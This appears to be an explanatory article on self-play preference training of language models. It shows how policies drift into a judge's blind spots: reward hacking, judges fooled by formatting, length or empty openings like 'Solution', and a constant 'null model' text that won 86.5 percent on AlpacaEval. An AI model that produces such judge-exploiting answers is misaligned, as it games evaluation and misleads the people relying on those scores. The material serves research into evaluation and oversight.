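# Drift toward judge blind spots when language models are trained by self-play on preferences

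## Self-play training under a preference judge

Preference training adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a rater picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more probable. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model, called a preference judge, to compare the answers. In self-play, the competing answers all come from current or recent copies of the same model.

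Suppose a flaw in the judge makes it favour answers that quote a precise figure, whether or not the figure is right. A copy that stops inventing figures then loses comparisons to the copy that carries on, and one that invents more wins. Both copies can therefore end up inventing many figures, even though the judge has not changed. The way the game works determines how often this happens and whether competition between the copies causes it, slows it or merely hides it.

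### The game

A language model is a policy π that gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. A preference function P takes a prompt x and two answers, y and y', and returns the probability that y is better than y', written P(y ≻ y' | x). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Nobody knows that chance for answers the model has only just written, so training relies on a judge's estimate of it. From here on, P is the judge's preference function and P* is the true preference that it estimates. The judge has a blind spot on a set of answers if it ranks them above truly better ones by more than noise would explain.

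Preference functions obey a symmetry rule:

P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1

The two answers' scores in a comparison add up to one, so an answer compared with itself scores one half. A language model judge can break this rule because its verdict may depend on which answer comes first. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging each answer's scores restores the rule.

The win rate of one policy against another, P(π ≻ π'), is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, answers y from π and answers y' from π'. It is the judged win rate when computed with the judge's P and the true win rate when computed with P*. The win rate of a single answer against a policy, P(y ≻ π | x), is the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over answers y' from π.

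The Bradley–Terry model, an older approach, gives each answer a single number, its reward r, and derives the preference from the difference between two rewards: P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the model by assuming that a chooser perceives each reward with random error. Some researchers use a preference function instead because preferences can run in cycles. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no three numbers can satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Cycles can appear when a judge pools the votes of many people, even if each person ranks the answers consistently.

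With a cycle there is no single best answer to aim for. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore borrow a target from the theory of voting, the minimax winner. It is the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is highest:

π* = arg max over π of (min over π' of P(π ≻ π'))

In the cycle above, if each victory is certain, the minimax winner chooses a, b and c with probability one third each, and every opponent wins against it exactly half the time. When a reward function explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the best policy for that reward. If both players use the minimax winner, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. But the definition uses the judge's preferences, P, so a policy can be unbeatable under P and still lose badly under P*.

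### One round of training

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) present a version of self-play training that is practical for large models. In one of their set-ups, the policy is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge is PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion. The training data are about 60,000 prompts without answers.

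1. The current model writes K answers to each prompt.
2. The judge compares the answers with one another, in the simplest design all of them, which takes on the order of K² comparisons per prompt. Averaging the results gives each answer an estimated win rate against the current policy.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less. An answer at exactly one half stays where it is.
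4. The new model replaces the old one, both as the writer of answers and as the opponent.

The judge stays the same throughout. In idealized form, steps 3 and 4 are a single formula, which Wu and colleagues take from an established method for solving two-player games:

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π))

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3, and the judge picks a over b in 80 percent of comparisons. The win rate of a against the current policy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. For b it is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. With η = 1, the formula raises the probability of a from 70 percent to about 76 percent. The calculation doesn't use P*, so the step is the same whether a is the better or the worse answer.

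Wu and colleagues prove that if each update is exact, the average of all the policies over T rounds approaches the minimax winner, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The latest policy, the one a developer would normally release, has no such guarantee and may circle around the equilibrium instead.

Swamy and colleagues use the symmetry rule to prove that one network can play both sides of the game. If both players start from the same policy, the rule gives them the same objective, so they make the same update and begin the next round with identical policies. The same holds in every later round, so in this idealized version, whatever the judge rewards in one copy appears in the other at the same time.

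Several training methods build on this update or come close to it.

- Nash learning from human feedback, in the version that Munos and colleagues call Nash-MD, applies the update to a blend of the current policy and a fixed reference model, and uses that blend as the opponent too. This makes the latest policy converge, and not only the average.
- Self-Play Preference Optimization approximates the update by regression: it fits the change in an answer's log-probability to η times its estimated win rate minus one half.
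- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes one winner and one loser per prompt and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, relative to a reference model, with a loss that assumes Bradley–Terry preferences.

DPO was designed for fixed datasets, but developers also run it on fresh samples from the model, with a judge choosing the winner. This only partly resembles self-play. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that a related method, identity preference optimization, has exactly the same expected gradient as self-play when both answers come from the current policy. They found no such equivalence for DPO. When there are only two possible answers, DPO settles at the self-play equilibrium only if the judge is indifferent between them. Repeated DPO on a model's own samples therefore provides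 close evidence about self-play, but it does not solve quite the same game.

### Three kinds of judge

PairRM is a separate model that was trained on a set of comparisons and stays fixed while the policy learns. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) describe the problem with relying on such a judge in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. The comparisons usually cover a small part of all possible prompts and answer pairs, and no data constrain the judge outside that part. During training, the policy shifts toward answers that the judge overvalues, so optimization amplifies errors that might have averaged out in ordinary use.

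Munos and colleagues were more hopeful about judges that compare pairs. A reward model's score for one answer is an implicit comparison with the answers in its training data, so it depends on which answers those were. A preference model takes both answers as input and, given unlimited data, learns the same probabilities whichever policy wrote the answers. They suggest that working from preferences directly could help avoid reward hacking, where a system collects reward without doing what its designers intended. They concede that with a finite dataset, the judge's accuracy still depends on how much data lies near the answers being compared. Since every real dataset is finite, comparing pairs may reduce the problem but cannot remove it.

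Instead of training a judge, a developer can ask a separate, general language model which of two answers is better. Swamy and colleagues treat this prompted judge as interchangeable with a trained one, since their method needs only the judge's verdicts. Munos and colleagues propose using it as an initial preference model, which human comparisons can then refine. A prompted judge has the underlying model's errors, plus any introduced by the wording of the prompt.

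In self-rewarding training, the model or a copy of it judges its own answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies this arrangement with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that both writes and judges answers to school mathematics problems. Because the same model does both, a misconception that produces a wrong answer may also lead the judge to accept it.

Some systems train the judge along with the policy. *J-Zero* (2026) does so because a fixed judge limits improvement. It takes the judge's training labels from elsewhere in the loop, since a judge that learns from its own labels risks reinforcing its own biases. Training the judge also makes progress harder to measure, because its approval rate may rise either because the answers have improved or because the judge has become more lenient.

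### The KL penalty

Many of these methods also hold the policy near its starting point, usually with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model μ:

D_KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / μ(y)), summed over all answers y

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that μ rarely gives. For example, sampling n answers from μ and keeping the highest-scoring one produces a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand.

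In the penalized game, each player's payoff is its judged win rate, minus τ times its own divergence from the reference model μ, plus τ times its opponent's. The game is still symmetric, and Munos and colleagues show that it has exactly one equilibrium. For a fixed reward r, the solution has the closed form π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). A large τ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small τ lets it move further away to increase reward. The main reason for the penalty is coverage, meaning how well the judge's training data represent the answers it now has to compare. A judge is likely to be most accurate on answers like those in its training data, which often come from the reference model.

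The divergence penalty applies at the same rate whether or not a change improves the model, so it does not correct the judge's blind spots. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the model's behaviour considerably while adding little divergence.

The choice of anchor model also matters. In the plain self-play update, π_next is the policy π' that maximizes η · P(π' ≻ π) − D_KL(π' ‖ π). The KL penalty anchors each new policy to the previous copy, π, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model over many rounds. A developer can limit that distance by adding a second penalty toward the starting model.

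A moving anchor is not harmful in itself. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model to summarize text and scored its summaries with a larger reward model in place of people. After ordinary training, the model's summaries won 59.6 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries. Moving the anchor to a later policy partway through training, without changing the reward model used in training, raised this to 67.5 percent. Also refitting that reward model, with more weight on comparisons typical of the current policy, raised it to 71.7 percent. These figures come from a single random seed, but they suggest that the original anchor had limited real improvement as well as errors.

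### Over-optimizing a fixed reward model

Training too hard against a fixed reward model eventually makes the answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized policies against the small ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. The gold score followed d(α − β·d) when the policy kept the best of n samples and d(α − β·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and its data. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early on the same curve, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in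 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same type of curve to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much data a given amount of optimization needs. They find that the attainable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Their experiments ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. For their smallest reward model, a plain log M fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing return. They tested the law by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, without training a policy. None of these experiments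 sets a policy against a copy of itself, so they show that a fixed evaluator becomes unreliable under heavy optimization, but not what effect a changing opponent adds.

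## What a judge's blind spot is

Some of a judge's errors do little harm in training, but they are dangerous for self-play when the judge picks the wrong winner and does so again whenever a similar answer comes up. Formenti and colleagues define a wrong verdict in a single comparison, and a blind spot is a set of answers that share such verdicts.

### Reversing a clear preference

For a chosen number ε, at least zero and below one half, a comparison is ε-adversarial if it meets two conditions:

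(P*(y ≻ y' | x) − ½) · (P(y ≻ y' | x) − ½) < 0

|P*(y ≻ y' | x) − ½| > ε

Formenti and colleagues use the average of several judges for P, but the definition works equally well for a single judge. The first condition holds when one probability is above one half and the other is below it, which means the judge reverses the true preference. The second requires the true preference to be more than ε away from a tie.

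One of their prompts quotes a passage about a restaurant that S. Truett Cathy opened in 1946, then asks who founded the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. One model named Cathy in a single sentence. Another also named him, but it quoted the passage back and wrongly added that the name "likely stands for Stephen Truett Cathy", when his first name was Samuel. Suppose that 85 percent of informed people prefer the short answer and the judge gives it a 40 percent chance of being better. The true preference is then 0.35 above a tie and the judge's is 0.10 below, so the product in the first condition, 0.35 × (−0.10), is negative. Because 0.35 is also greater than 0.3, the comparison is ε-adversarial even at ε = 0.3.

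Now suppose the second answer had only reworded the first. People might split 52 to 48 in favour of the first answer, and the judge might give it 45 percent. This is also a reversal, but the true preference is only 0.02 from a tie, so at ε = 0.1 it doesn't count as a blind spot. Without the second condition, a judge would seem to have blind spots wherever two answers are about equally good.

The meaning of ε depends on how one interprets P*. If P* is the share of people who prefer an answer, setting ε = 0.1 excludes questions on which at most 60 percent of people agree. If P* is the probability that a single decision maker assigns to preferring the answer, as Formenti and colleagues recommend, the same setting excludes questions on which the decision maker is at most 60 percent sure.

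One reversed comparison rarely matters, because the model may never write that answer again, but it does matter when many answers share the feature that misled the judge, such as a guess at a missing detail.

### Noise, cycles and wrong margins

Suppose a judge knows the true preference but flips each verdict at random with probability q. Its preference function is then

P − ½ = (1 − 2q) · (P* − ½)

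With q = 0.2, a true preference of 0.80 shrinks to 0.68. For any q below 0.5, the shrunken preference stays on the same side of 0.5 as the true one, so averaging enough verdicts recovers the right winner. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic verifiers, gives a similar result for verifiers that accept or reject one answer at a time, where random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A policy can learn to trigger an error only if the error is systematic.

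In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic errors differ from random ones by planting each kind in an otherwise accurate checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the models stopped using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then stalled below its normal level. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker scored single answers, so the experiment doesn't show how two copies of a model would respond to systematic errors.

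Reassuring results about noisy rewards therefore don't apply to blind spots. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies noise in coding rewards, but it draws new noise each time a prompt is repeated and states that its controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

A cycle in the true preference is not an error either. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a to b, 60 percent prefer b to c and 60 percent prefer c to a. A judge that returns 0.6 for all three comparisons is right. A reward model that gets the first two right must reverse the third, even though the true preference there is 0.1 away from a tie. If people's preferences instead form a consistent ranking and the judge's verdicts form a cycle, the judge has reversed at least one preference.

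The third contrast is with a judge that picks the right winner but gets the margin wrong. If 90 percent of people prefer a to b and the judge returns 0.6, both numbers are above one half, so the judge has not reversed the preference. In the self-play update, with only these two answers available, the log-odds of a over b grow by η · (P(a ≻ b) − ½) per round. Using 0.6 instead of 0.9 makes the step a quarter of the correct size but leaves its direction correct. Margins matter more when preferences are cyclic, because they set the proportions of the equilibrium mixture, and under a KL penalty, because a weak preference may not justify moving far from the reference model.

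### Thin data and held-out accuracy

Random noise in labels averages out only if someone keeps collecting new ones. A judge trained once on a fixed set of comparisons gets no new labels to correct it, so where labels are few, a chance error in them can become a permanent error in the judge.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyze a case with three possible answers, where the data cover a good answer well and a bad one hardly at all. If the true rewards of these two answers differ by one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the bad answer a 27 percent chance of winning any single comparison between them. If the bad answer appears in only one comparison and wins it, nothing else in the data contradicts that result. They prove that DPO and several related methods can then end up at least 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from zero to one, with a probability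 of about 10 percent or more. Staying close to the starting model does not prevent this. Their proof concerns methods that learn directly from a fixed dataset, without a separate judge, but a judge trained on the same labels would have just as little evidence about the bad answer.

Judges that compare pairs may need more data than reward models do. In an example by Formenti and colleagues, K answers to one prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and annotators label each pair n times. If a single reward per answer explains the preferences, a reward model can learn about each answer from all K − 1 of its comparisons, whereas a judge that treats every pair separately has only n labels for each pair. The upper bound on the worst error is larger for the pairwise judge by a factor that grows like √K, and by their formulas it is about six times larger for 100 answers at 95 percent confidence. Real preference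 models share information between pairs, so the gap should be smaller in practice. Still, the calculation is a reason for caution about the hope of Munos and colleagues that comparing pairs would make reward hacking less likely.

Developers usually test a judge on comparisons held out from its training. The resulting accuracy is an average over the answers in that test set, but training the policy changes which answers the judge has to compare. Suppose 1 percent of test comparisons contain a feature that always makes the judge choose wrongly, and the judge gets 90 percent of the others right. Its accuracy is 89.1 percent. If the policy learns to produce the feature and 80 percent of comparisons come to contain it, the same judge's accuracy falls to 18 percent.

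Something similar happened in the arithmetic experiment, where Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. In one comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though its overall error rate was higher.

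Accuracy also predicts gains poorly with ordinary reward models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model treated as ground truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. This held even after they adjusted the accuracy score to ignore errors that were probably harmless according to their theory.

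Their explanation also limits what a developer can learn from the definition of a blind spot, because whether a reversed comparison damages training depends on what the policy already tends to write. If a judge ranks a bad answer above a better one but scores both below the policy's average, training usually makes both less likely. Errors on answers the model almost never writes also have little effect. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common answer had 0.8, and the rest had −1. With correct rewards, the policy settled on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the mediocre answer wrongly received −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

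Held-out accuracy is more useful when the policy doesn't change. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model chooses the best of several samples. For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the policy and the reward model were trained from the same base model. The difference may be because choosing among samples doesn't change the policy, so the judge keeps scoring fairly familiar answers.

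### Blind spots in real judges

Length and formatting are the best-known weaknesses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five language model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favoured markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for two human annotators and 53 percent for GPT-4o, the fifth judge.

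The judges differed more on length. Soumik took the share of verdicts for a padded answer and subtracted the share for the shorter original. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned toward the shorter answer. The order of the answers made almost no difference, though it had been a serious problem for earlier judges.

By the definition above, these are biases but not yet blind spots. The human annotators also slightly preferred markdown, so the judges mostly exaggerated a human preference. A test for blind spots has to give the attractive formatting to the worse answer.

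In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) annotated 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge (50 comparisons for each) and recorded how often various models chose the better answer. They then repeated the test with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for the judge to apply.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average with rubric |
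|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58% | 50% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 38% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% | 46% | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 28% | 50% | 75% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the worse answer in more than two thirds of the length and formatting comparisons, so its errors on these pairs followed a pattern that a policy could learn. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as guessing on formatting and tone. With 50 pairs per category, differences of a few points mean little. Because the pairs test known weaknesses, the scores do not measure how often judges fail on ordinary answers. Rubrics helped every model, but even the best chose the worse answer about one time in six. None of the models tested is its developer's newest.

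Other blind spots are much stranger. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model from 2023 compared answers in pairs, it won 86.5 percent of the time after a correction for length, although people would almost never prefer such an answer. Constant texts that simply asked for a high score won less than 1 percent of the time. The successful text confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers, and the researchers tuned it by repeatedly querying GPT-4. The result shows how extreme a reversal of the true preference can be, but it is now old, and a model in ordinary training might never come across that text.

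Zhao, Liu and colleagues found a simpler trick by accident (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). During one training run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them as correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer, including single punctuation marks. On one set of questions from many subjects, the average acceptance rate was 51 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 66 percent for LLaMA3-70B, 10 percent for GPT-4o, and below 1 percent for OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4. On a second set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" in 10.8 percent of cases.

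Taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, as one would expect from a systematic error. But when the researchers retrained the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong, the new judges accepted almost none of the test responses. These judges assess one answer against a reference, so the rates don't show how often an empty opening would beat a real answer in a direct comparison. The training run does show that a policy can reach a blind spot without anyone directing it there.

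### Searching for a judge's errors

The retraining worked because Zhao and colleagues already knew what to look for. Formenti and colleagues tried to find unknown errors by training two language models to search for comparisons on which judges disagree. The idea is that judges trained on limited data will make similar predictions where the data determine the answer and different ones elsewhere.

People would have been too slow to label every new comparison, so a large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, served as a synthetic oracle whose verdicts defined the true preference. Five small judges, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, learned from separate sets of roughly 10,000 comparisons. Their average prediction agreed with the oracle on 75.7 percent of held-out comparisons. The variance of their five predictions predicted errors moderately well. The error rate was 8 percent in the tenth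 of comparisons where the judges disagreed least and 40.6 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most.

The search is a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader model first writes an answer and a Follower model then reads it and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower for raising the variance and the Leader for lowering it, with a KL penalty to keep both models near their starting point. The uncertainty of the average prediction was a slightly better warning sign than variance, but it would have been a poor training target because the Follower could maximize it by copying the Leader's answer. When two answers are identical, every judge gives each a probability of one half of being preferred.

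The Leader has to keep learning too, or the Follower may exploit patterns in its responses. On a test of instruction following, the Follower met all the requirements in 28 percent of the prompts when the researchers froze the Leader, and in 35 percent when both models learned.

After training, the researchers had the two models answer new prompts and compared the results with those of the untrained pair. They flagged a comparison if its variance was high enough to be in the top tenth for the untrained pair. They also collected 11 oracle verdicts on each of 1,600 comparisons from each pair to estimate the true preference.

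| | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged, and judges reverse the oracle | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Same, with the oracle more than 0.3 from a tie | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All reversals, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The search more than doubled the yield of flagged reversals, and the gain was larger for clear preferences. The last row shows that the judges made fewer errors overall on the trained models' answers, but disagreement could reveal a larger number of them. About 30 percent of the flagged comparisons were errors, against roughly 44 percent for the untrained pair. If labels are the main expense, it might be cheaper to generate more answers with the untrained models and label only the flagged comparisons, unless the search finds kinds of error that this approach would miss.

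Disagreement also misses errors that the judges share. About half of the reversals on the trained models' answers fell below the disagreement threshold, as did nearly nine in ten of those on the untrained models' answers. The judges may have disagreed mildly on some of these and agreed on the wrong winner in others. Shared mistakes are quite likely because all five judges started from the same base model and learned from the same oracle.

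The oracle may have blind spots too. DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier model from the same developer, did worst of the five judges in the table above on misleading length and formatting. If the oracle shares some of that weakness, the small judges may have been right in a few of the recorded reversals. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the judges on the comparisons they found, so it is unknown whether correcting these errors would make the judges safer to train against.

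## How two copies of a model drift into a blind spot

A blind spot does harm only if training leads the policy into it. A game with three possible answers shows how that happens. Suppose a user asks why a bridge closed. Answer A is accurate and explains the cause. Answer P is plain and true but gives little detail. Answer E is empty but looks impressive, with headings and confident phrasing, and doesn't give the cause. The table gives the probability that the first answer of each pair wins, under the true preference and under two flawed judges.

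| Comparison | True preference | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A against E | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| P against E | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Both judges are right about A and P but overrate E. Judge 1 prefers E to everything else. Judge 2 still narrowly puts A first but greatly overrates E against P.

### When the empty answer beats the good one

Judge 1 reverses the true preference in both comparisons that involve E. In Formenti and colleagues' terms, the comparison of A with E is ε-adversarial for any ε below 0.4, and the comparison of P with E is ε-adversarial for any ε below 0.2.

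Under judge 1, a policy that always gives E scores one half against itself and more than one half against any other policy, so it is the unique minimax winner. Under the true preference, the minimax winner is the policy that always gives A, which beats E nine times out of ten. If self-play reaches its target here, the model will always give E, the worst of the three answers.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use a similar game in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* to prove a limit on any method that relies on a flawed judge. They study methods that choose among a model's samples without retraining it. Their judge slightly prefers one answer to each of the others and calls every other comparison a tie. This favourite may really be the best answer, or a rival may narrowly beat it. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the safest choice is to give the favourite half the time. The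 minimax winner always gives the favourite, so when the rival is better, it falls short by twice as much as the safest choice.

A policy approaches the minimax winner gradually, and the path it takes matters. Let a, p and e be the shares of A, P and E in the model's answers, starting at a = 0.30, p = 0.69 and e = 0.01. Under judge 1, the win rates against this mixture are 0.705 for A, 0.409 for P and 0.629 for E. The multiplicative update with η = 2 multiplies each share by exp(2 × win rate), which is about 4.10 for A, 2.27 for P and 3.52 for E. After rescaling to sum to 1, the shares are 0.435, 0.553 and 0.012. Repeating this update gives the following run.

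| Step | A | P | E | True win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The model improves for the first few steps. The accurate answer, A, replaces the plain one and reaches a share of 0.89 at step 7. The true win rate against the starting model peaks at 0.67 at step 6, when about one answer in eighteen is empty. The empty answer, E, then replaces A. By step 13 the model is worse than the starting model. By step 19 more than nine answers in ten are empty, and the true win rate falls toward 0.24, E's win rate against the starting mixture.

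The judge's accuracy falls during training. When two samples from the starting model differ, judge 1 picks the right winner about 95 percent of the time. At step 7, it does so in only 30 percent of differing pairs, most of which now compare A with E.

The step numbers depend on η. With a smaller step size, the same drift takes more rounds, so nineteen steps here do not correspond to nineteen rounds of real training.

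### Why improvement makes the exploit pay

E wins in the end because of what happens to P. The judged win rates of A and E against the current mixture are:

P(A ≻ π) = 0.5a + 0.8p + 0.3e

P(E ≻ π) = 0.7a + 0.6p + 0.5e

Subtracting the first from the second, and using the fact that the three shares add up to one, gives

P(E ≻ π) − P(A ≻ π) = 0.2a − 0.2p + 0.2e = 0.2 · (1 − 2p)

E therefore outgrows A exactly when P's share is below one half. While most opposing answers are plain, A is the better reply because it beats P 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for E. Once plain answers become scarce, the comparison between A and E matters more, and judge 1 favors E. In the run above, P's share drops below one half at step 2, long before anything looks wrong. With P nearly gone, the odds of E over A grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, at every step.

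Swamy and colleagues describe the self-play update as reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the current policy. This helps explain the drift into the blind spot, because the reward for writing E rises as the model's other answers improve, even though the judge's verdict on each pair stays fixed.

The threshold of one half comes from the particular numbers. In general, let m be the amount by which E's win rate over A exceeds one half, and let d be the amount by which A does better than E against P. E then outgrows A when

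p < m / (m + d)

Judge 1 has m = 0.2 and d = 0.2. If it preferred E to A only 55 percent of the time, m would be 0.05 and the takeover would not begin until P's share fell below one fifth. P's share would still fall that far, because the model keeps replacing plain answers with accurate ones, so a milder error of this kind delays the takeover but does not prevent it.

### The same judge with a frozen opponent

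If judge 1 is kept but new answers are always compared with those of the starting model, P's share on the opposing side stays at 0.69. A therefore remains the best reply at every step, with a win rate under judge 1 of 0.705, compared with 0.629 for E. The odds of E over A shrink by about 14 percent per step. After ten steps, nearly 99 percent of answers are A, and the true win rate against the starting model settles at 0.71.

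In this game, the model drifts into the blind spot only when its opponent improves along with it. The judge, the starting model and the update rule are the same in both runs, so the opponent's improvement causes the drift.

However, this protection depends on the frozen model being mediocre. If training had begun from a better model, with shares of 0.60 for A, 0.39 for P and 0.01 for E, P's share would already be below one half, and E would beat even the frozen opponent more often than A would, by 0.659 to 0.615. The same thing would happen if a developer replaced the frozen model with a checkpoint from step 2 of the self-play run. A mixture of frozen and current opponents helps only if most of the answers come from the frozen model. Once the current model has stopped writing P, the frozen model would have to supply more than 72 percent of the opposing answers to keep A ahead, because P must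 make up over half of all opposing answers and makes up only 0.69 of the frozen model's (0.5 divided by 0.69).

This contrast requires a judge whose margins don't fit any set of rewards, so a judge built on a reward model could not produce it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every opponent, because σ(r(y) − r(y')) rises with r(y) whatever y' is. If judge 1 followed that model, its preferences for A over P and for E over A would imply that E beats P about 90 percent of the time. E would then be the best reply from the first step, whether the opponent was frozen or moving, and the choice of opponent would affect only the speed of the drift.

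Such margins are plausible for a judge that reads both answers together. An accurate answer stands out for its content when compared with a thin one, while the choice between a polished but empty answer and a thin one is closer. When the judge compares the accurate answer with the empty one, both look substantial, and it may choose the empty one for its polish.

### When the empty answer beats only the weak one

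Judge 2 has a different blind spot, the comparison between E and P. It puts the preference for E over P at 85 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. It ranks A and E in the right order, although it shrinks a true preference of 90 percent to 55 percent.

Against the frozen starting model, E now has a judged win rate of about 0.727 and A only 0.708. The best reply to the frozen model is therefore to write only empty answers, though a policy that did so would truly win only 24 percent of comparisons with that model. Because the two win rates are close, the multiplicative update shifts toward E slowly. A's share rises first, E's share overtakes it after about 90 steps, and E's share passes 90 percent at step 148. An optimizer that searched directly for the best reply would reach E without A rising first.

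Self-play with the same judge ends at A. The difference between the two judged win rates is now

P(E ≻ π) − P(A ≻ π) = 0.05 · (2p − 1)

This game reverses the first. E outgrows A only while P's share is above one half, which holds for the first two updates. E's share rises to about 2.7 percent at step 5, with most of the gain coming from P, and then declines. The odds of E over A eventually fall by about 10 percent per step, and the true win rate against the start approaches 0.71.

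Here the moving opponent prevents the failure. Training favored E only because it beat plain answers so convincingly, and E loses that advantage once the opponent stops writing plain answers. The frozen opponent never stops writing them, so E keeps its advantage.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the flawed answer beats good answers or only weak ones. The judge compares each answer with the model's earlier answers if the opponent is frozen, and with its current answers if the opponent is moving. As the model improves, it drifts toward the flaw if the judge prefers the flawed answer to good ones, and away from it if the judge overrates the flawed answer only beside weak ones. To find out which case applies, a developer has to compare suspect answers with the best answers available, because comparing them with typical answers from the starting model would give the wrong impression of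 both judges.

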